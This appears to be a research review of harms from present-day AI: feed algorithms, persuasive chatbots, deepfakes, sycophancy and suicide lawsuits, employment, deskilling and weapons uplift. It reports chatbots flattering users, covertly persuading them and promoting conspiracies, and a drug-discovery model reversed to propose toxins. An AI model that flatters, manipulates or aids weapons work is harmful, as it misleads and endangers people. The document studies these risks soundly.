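
Seeing more hostile posts does not necessarily make people more hostile. The largest tests of this link took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in a collaboration between academics and the platforms' owner, Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one test, in which randomly chosen users got a chronological feed for three months. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), these users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their affective polarization (dislike of the other party and its supporters) did not change detectably. Removing reshared posts from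 people's feeds made no detectable difference to it either.

A third experiment tested whether echo chambers affect political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for some of the 23,377 users in their sample. After up to three months, the change had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

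These results weakened the popular view that feeds were making Americans more divided, but they had limits. Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to suppress false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the comparison group in the chronological-feed study therefore had an unusually restrictive algorithm. They estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views in that period. The experiments also changed only individual participants' feeds. Their friends, newspapers and politicians were still exposed to the ordinary algorithm, so the comparison would miss any effect that spreads through a whole society.

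A later experiment on X suggests another possible reason for the null results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to use either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no detectable effect. The algorithm led people who were new to it to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already chosen. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss its earlier effects. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the algorithm's existing users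 in ways the researchers could not observe.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. The experiments that have changed it targeted hostile posts or added better ones. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week in mid-2024, and a language model to identify posts that expressed hatred of opponents or support for undemocratic practices. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees when they moved these posts down the feed and fell by 2.5 degrees when they added more. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges that almost reach zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were the cause.

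Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 participants. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. On average, the changes reduced the researchers' index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on support for political violence. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

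Piccardi and colleagues equate the effect they found with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. This conveys the effect's size, but survey answers that shift after a week may shift back, whereas the national trend has lasted for decades. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization had grown fastest among the Americans least likely to use the internet, so social media is very unlikely to have started it. Feed algorithms do add to political hostility, though only slightly in the experiments that measured this. No one has measured how much they have added across a whole country over many years.

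### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

All these experiments took place in the United States, but the most serious accusation against a feed concerns Myanmar. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. If a ranking algorithm was responsible for even a modest part of this violence, a very simple kind of AI has already contributed to catastrophic harm.

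Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's written report that year was more careful. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users regarded it as the internet, and criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. But it said that how far posts had led to real violence still needed independent examination, and the mission regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar.

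Amnesty International concluded in its 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses against them. Amnesty relied on interviews with refugees and on internal company documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to one document, more than 70% of the views of a video featuring Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from the feature that suggests another video when one ends. This is direct evidence of amplification, but the document dates from 2020, three years after the 2017 massacres.

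The algorithm's effect in Myanmar is very hard to separate from other causes. Mobile phones, internet access and Facebook all spread through the country in the few years after 2013, so no similar region had one without the others. Violence between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine State had already displaced about 140,000 people in 2012, when hardly anyone was online. The main perpetrators in 2017 were soldiers, who had orders regardless of what their feeds showed them. The army also ran a covert propaganda operation on Facebook, as *The New York Times* reported in 2018. Hateful posts from popular pages would have reached many followers under a chronological feed too. The failure was also partly in moderation rather than ranking. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts.

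Researchers have overcome similar difficulties elsewhere. In a 2014 study of the Rwandan genocide, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good reception of a radio station that incited killing to villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of participation in the violence to the broadcasts. Facebook's role in spreading hatred in Myanmar is well documented, and the company acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent it. But nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much of the violence there would have happened without the platform's ranking algorithm.

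### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, which selects from existing posts, a chatbot can write a new argument for each person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy before and after discussing it by text for a median of 14 minutes. The strongest human group in that experiment was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

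Most of the AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false. In a separate test, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI increased donations by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser increased them by 7 pence.

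Harm from systems that beat world champions at persuasion would not show that below-human skill is enough. Evidence on weaker systems comes from late summer 2024, when researchers had more than 2,300 Americans talk to chatbots about the presidential election for about six minutes. Supporters of Kamala Harris who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump, according to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* in Science News. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that newer models also outperform standard campaign advertisements.

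Chatbots can also persuade people to believe false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models instructed to promote the theory raised belief in it substantially, just as models instructed to refute it lowered belief. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Whether persuasive AI misleads people therefore depends a good deal on the developer's choices.

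These researchers all arranged the persuasive conversation themselves. In daily life, a person has to start one, or a chatbot has to bring up the subject without driving the person away. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the second possibility. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 registered voters use it regularly for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

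The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a margin of error that just reaches zero. A single openly persuasive conversation, held with other participants at the end, moved it by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the estimates were 1 and 21 percentage points. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, since only a third of the treated group had encountered the topic after five weeks. Forty percent never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did, it was about 0.06 SD for each of them. That is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark persuades much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

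The two findings are compatible because total influence depends on both how persuasive a conversation is and how many people have one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they contacted again five to ten months later. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise distinguishes the ability to persuade from real influence.

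Chatbots have therefore probably not worsened political manipulation on a large scale so far. However, the field experiment covered one policy and one style of covert persuasion, and its margin of error on the yes-or-no question was nearly three points either way. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could change the result of a very close election with an effect too small for that experiment to detect.

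### Deepfakes in elections

A deepfake is a realistic but false image, video or recording made with AI. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes. It appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost by about five points, and many foreign commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that this conclusion had little support. Nobody had measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it, and Slovak voters had long been exposed to disinformation from politicians and pro-Russian media.

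In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant admitted commissioning the call, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Biden still won easily. The call shows how cheaply someone can now impersonate a president, but it doesn't show that such calls keep people from voting.

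Broader reviews of that period also found little effect. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during the 2024 British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in elections worldwide that year. Half were not meant to deceive, as when a candidate used an AI voice to address voters in another language. Kapoor and Narayanan also judged that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing a real video.

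These reviews looked for changed election results, which is a high bar, and they predate today's video generators. A deepfake can also harm the person it depicts or give politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by falsely calling a true scandal misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen video of it. If people stop trusting video, the excuse may start to work against video evidence too, but nobody has shown that this has happened. It is doubtful that deepfakes have changed election results, and their effect on voters' ability to tell what is real is mostly unmeasured.

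### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Worry about how chatbots affect their users' minds began with ELIZA, one of the simplest chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1966, and its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence the user typed for keywords and turned part of it into a question or prompt, changing "my" to "your". If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask them to talk more about their family. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase, such as a request to go on.

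Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the chatbot ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". These were anecdotes, and wanting privacy with a program is not a delusion, but they do show that people will confide in a program that has almost no ability.

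Modern chatbots add fluent conversation, constant availability and a tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. This is one source of sycophancy, and it resembles the problem with feeds. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed plainly bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. In early tests, a small number of users had liked the new version.

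In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The experiments provide causal evidence that chatbots can worsen ordinary quarrels, at least in the short term, but they don't cover mental illness.

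The most serious allegations have come from bereaved families. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The company and its partner Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had considered suicide before he began using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that November, four of them over suicides.

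If the families' accounts are right, these are serious harms, and they involve systems that few people would have called human-level. But even a strong lawsuit about one person would not show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides overall. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Neither number shows that ChatGPT caused a crisis. In an American government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. OpenAI's figures cover a different population, period and set of behaviours, so comparing them with the survey can't establish whether ChatGPT's users are at higher risk than other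 people.

Many ChatGPT users would also die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. About 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, according to the World Health Organization, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, more than 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,400 a week, though the true figure would depend on their ages and countries. Some would have talked to ChatGPT about their despair shortly before they died, and their families would find the conversations. Court cases also leave out anyone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or a doctor.

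Experiments have not settled the question. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. The heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. In a trial of 210 adults the same year, symptoms of depression fell further among people given Therabot, a therapy chatbot, than among people on a waiting list. Clinicians monitored those conversations, which doesn't happen when a teenager uses a commercial chatbot.

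Chatbots may relieve distress in some settings and deepen it in others. Research has shown that they can make people more overconfident in personal conflicts in the short term. It is plausible that they have worsened suicide risk or psychosis in individual cases, but the effect across the population has not been measured. If using ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by 1%, the difference would be about 700 deaths a year, far too few to stand out in national statistics.

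## Can mediocre automation damage jobs and skills?

Employers keep payroll records, so AI's effect on jobs is easier to look for than its effect on suicide. Machines have been replacing people at particular tasks for two centuries without leaving most people out of work, partly because cheaper goods left customers with more money to spend on other people's labour. But a mediocre machine may save too little money to create much of this extra spending.

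### Why a small saving can be worse than a large one

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe two opposing effects of automation. The displacement effect is the loss of work for people whose tasks a machine takes over. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour in other tasks that lower costs create. A "so-so" technology is just good enough to replace workers but lowers costs very little, so it causes the usual displacement with hardly any productivity effect.

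Suppose a factory makes a product that takes two tasks, each costing $100 by hand, and employs 100 people on each task. A machine that can do only one of the tasks eliminates the same 100 jobs whether it does the task for $98 or $40, but it lowers the product's cost from $200 to $198 in the first case and to $140 in the second. If prices follow costs and each 1% off the price raises sales by about 2%, the $40 machine roughly doubles sales, and the factory needs 204 people for the remaining task, slightly more than the 200 it employed before. The $98 machine raises sales by only 2%, so the factory employs 102 people.

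The outcome depends on how much more customers buy. If they buy only enough extra to keep their total spending the same, the factory employs 143 people with the cheap machine and 101 with the expensive one. If they buy no more than before, it employs 100 people with either machine, and any new jobs have to come from what customers do with the money they save. The example leaves out the people who build and maintain the machines, and the jobs other industries lose when customers switch to this product.

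A firm has reason to buy the expensive machine anyway, because it keeps the saving of 2 and does not bear the losses of the workers it replaces. Sometimes a firm saves money by shifting work to others, as when a supermarket's self-checkout leaves customers to scan their own shopping. Firms also misjudge. Acemoglu's example, in an article from MIT Sloan, is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which caused delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later called a mistake. Tesla bore those losses itself, so it had a strong reason to correct the mistake, but a so-so technology is more likely to last when the losses fall on other people.

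Whether a machine is "so-so" depends on how much it saves, not on how intelligent it is. A brilliant AI model that cost 98 to run would be so-so, but the power loom, which had no intelligence, saved too much to count as so-so.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe a third effect, in which new technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. They attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. So-so automation would produce this pattern, though productivity growth can be weak for many other reasons. A later survey by Restrepo found wide but qualitative support for the displacement effect, though most of the research concerned industrial robots and older software.

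### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on recent AI comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, using ratings made with GPT-4 of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

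They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

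Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those in which they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell in the first kind, with no similar decline in the second. One possible reason for the decline is that language models are best at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

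Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose education the pandemic may have disrupted. When the researchers adjusted for education, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. That adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect if AI affects educated work most. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later fall reversed that boom. The researchers estimate that these occupations' relative position rose by 13 points and then fell by 30, so the reversal can't explain 17 points of the fall.

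Higher interest rates are another possible cause, because rates began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three economists replied that rates affect overall employment but do not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their main estimate was almost unchanged.

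Other studies have found little or no effect. In 2025, Yale's Budget Lab compared the pace of change in Americans' mix of occupations with that of earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet, and found no clear disruption. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots did no better or worse than nonusers, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two.

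These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in exposed occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed workers is less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample, so a study of total employment could easily miss it. The Danish study followed people in work, so it could also miss applicants whom no one hired. Its data ended in 2024, and the gap in the ADP data was still widening after that, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

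The data sources also disagree. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in a large national survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey. The ADP sample is mostly larger firms, so some young people may have found similar work at employers it doesn't cover. The 19% figure is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole.

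In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) similarly found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. More than a year before OpenAI announced an "AGI era", the gap had already reached 15%, so if AI caused much of this fall, systems below human level can reduce opportunities for many people. A poor start to a career can also have lasting effects. The economists Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who left college in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took roughly ten years to catch up. Nobody knows whether the current decline in hiring will end as recessions do.

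### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Firms that hire fewer beginners may later have fewer experts. In a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide, automating entry-level tasks can slow long-run growth because novices no longer pick up practical knowledge by working beside experts. Existing experts might also lose their skills through lack of practice.

Evidence that automation can erode skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three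 months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

A drop of six percentage points in a few months would be alarming if AI caused it, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could explain the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

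Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. If lost skill were the only change, the software should have made up for at least some of the loss, since it raised detection by about eight points in earlier trials. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that the later patients or working conditions also differed.

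A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was no better or worse than the first.

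Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be a temporary lapse in attention that ends when doctors know they are working without AI. The Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss, because some beginners did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase and the added experience could have hidden a decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so support for the claim is thin, although people often repeat it as established.

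### Learning with a chatbot

Experiments on learning provide stronger evidence of harm, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They scored even higher in practice, but about the same as the control group in the exam.

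Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, found a similar problem among adults in early 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who worked alone, and they did not finish significantly faster. The assistant resembled a so-so technology because it reduced learning while saving little time. Participants who asked it to explain its work learned more than those who only had it write the code.

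Other AI tools have improved learning. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class. In all these experiments, the result depends on whether students still have to do the thinking. A more capable model can help or harm learning.

Evidence on critical thinking in general is weaker. An MIT study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble quoting their own essays. People who do less work on an essay will remember less of it, so these results don't show that ChatGPT users became worse at thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such findings as early evidence of a risk to human autonomy, meaning people's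 ability to make informed choices and act on them. It warns that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

### Could good advice destroy shared knowledge?

AI advice might harm a society even if each person gains from it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community where good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to the shared general knowledge. For example, a programmer who fixes an unusual bug might post the solution online. In the model, AI gives good advice about particular cases, so people study less and add less to what others know.

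General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. In the model, its level in the next period is 1 / (s + 1 / (K + L)), where K is the current level, L is what people newly learn and s is how much the world changes. If K and L are both 10 and s is 0.05, the level stays at 10 because new learning exactly makes up for what is lost. If AI halves new learning to 5, knowledge falls to 8.6 in the next period and eventually settles at 7.8.

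These illustrative numbers hold learning fixed at 5. In the full model, learning falls further as general knowledge declines, because studying a case is less useful to someone who doesn't understand the subject. If people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, knowledge can then fall to zero. The model sets the cost of effort e at e^α/α, and knowledge that has nearly vanished can recover if α is above 1.25 but falls to zero if α is below that. Nobody has measured α for real learners, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) lists as one of five objections to the model.

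It also objects that the basic model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that AI has helped scientists design new proteins, and they studied a version of the model in which AI adds knowledge. In that version, some general knowledge always survives, although human learning can still shrink.

The best evidence for the first step of the argument comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people had less access to the chatbot or less use for it. Posts by experienced users fell about as much as posts by beginners, so the site lost more than just easy questions. But the decline in public posting doesn't show that programmers know less.

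The model also provides little support for worries about mediocre AI. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge* (2026) explains that modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while the harm outweighs the benefit when AI is very accurate. Very accurate AI could still be far below human level in general, since it only has to be good at advising on particular cases. The model therefore supports the claim that AI can cause harm without general ability.

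### When would a more capable system do more damage?

More capable AI could displace far more people than so-so machines would. In the factory example, the cheap machine saved jobs only because it could not do the second task. If a later machine does both tasks for 40 each, the product costs 80 and sales rise more than sixfold, but the factory employs nobody on either task. For a given set of tasks, workers are usually better off with the machine that cuts costs more, but a machine that takes over more tasks can leave them worse off however much it saves.

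Human-level AI could also do many of the new tasks that would otherwise create jobs, as they have in the past. People might still find work, because customers prefer a person for some services or because computing power is too scarce to automate everything. But that work might not pay enough to live on. Some researchers also fear that people whose labour is no longer needed would lose political influence, as part of what they call gradual disempowerment.

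Mediocre automation is therefore worse for employment than better automation only when the machine is good enough to replace people, a better one would have replaced the same people, and the better one's larger savings would have created work that people still do best. Otherwise, a weak system usually does less damage to employment because firms have less reason to use it.

The conditions are different for skills. Losing them does the most harm when a system is reliable enough that people stop practising but still fails often enough that someone needs to notice. If software found every adenoma and never broke down, it would matter little whether doctors could still find them unaided. A better system may fail less often but leave fewer people able to recognise the remaining failures.

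## Can AI with one dangerous skill help cause mass casualties?

Mediocre AI systems mostly do unintended damage, but a system with one dangerous skill could help someone who sets out to kill many people. Such a person can usually plan, raise money and adapt when something goes wrong. They may lack one scarce skill, such as designing a poison or breaking into a protected network. An AI system that supplies this skill needs no goals or general judgement of its own, because its user has both.

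Transformer gives the example of a malicious expert who develops a new weapon with a specialised biological model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts more weight on the possibility that one motivated person with AI might do what once took a team of experts. A narrow tool may be enough for an expert, who can already run a laboratory and recognise a bad suggestion. A novice needs help with everything from choosing equipment to working out why an experiment failed, and a system that can give all that help is much less narrow.

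Transformer also compares an AI system with one dangerous skill to a gun in the hands of a toddler. But unlike a gun, which is a finished weapon that anyone can fire, a design for a molecule is only one part of an attack. How much danger a single skill adds depends on how hard the rest of the attack is to carry out.

### A drug-discovery program that proposed poisons

The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described it in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). The company's program generated molecules, predicted how useful and how poisonous each would be, and normally marked down the poisonous ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers reversed that preference and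 ran the program.

In less than six hours, the program produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons, although none of these had been in its training data. Some of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than any known agent.

This program was about as narrow as Deep Blue. It couldn't hold a conversation, make a plan or order a chemical, so it is good evidence that AI can have a dangerous skill without human-level general ability. It is much weaker evidence that such a skill can help cause mass casualties, because the researchers made none of the molecules and the predictions of extreme toxicity remain untested. VX itself dates from the 1950s, and an attacker would learn little from a list containing it that they couldn't learn in a library.

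Making and using such a weapon is a separate problem. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far short of the mass death the sect hoped for. Aum already knew which poison it wanted but struggled to produce and spread it, and a program that proposes molecules would not have helped with either task.

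### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

Language models might help with those later stages, since they can answer questions about practical work. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026). But answering an expert's questions correctly doesn't show that a model can get a beginner through an experiment.

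The largest public test of the second ability is a trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants' tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using one not known to cause disease. Half could use the leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, while the rest had only the internet.

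Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

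The range is wide because the work was harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for about 40% of people with AI and 19% of people without it to finish. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit from mid-2025 models than against a moderate one.

What newer models might do depends partly on why the beginners failed. If they failed because their hands were clumsy, improving the written advice would change little. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. They re-examined one task in which participants had to choose materials before doing the practical work, a choice that can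 be made entirely at a computer.

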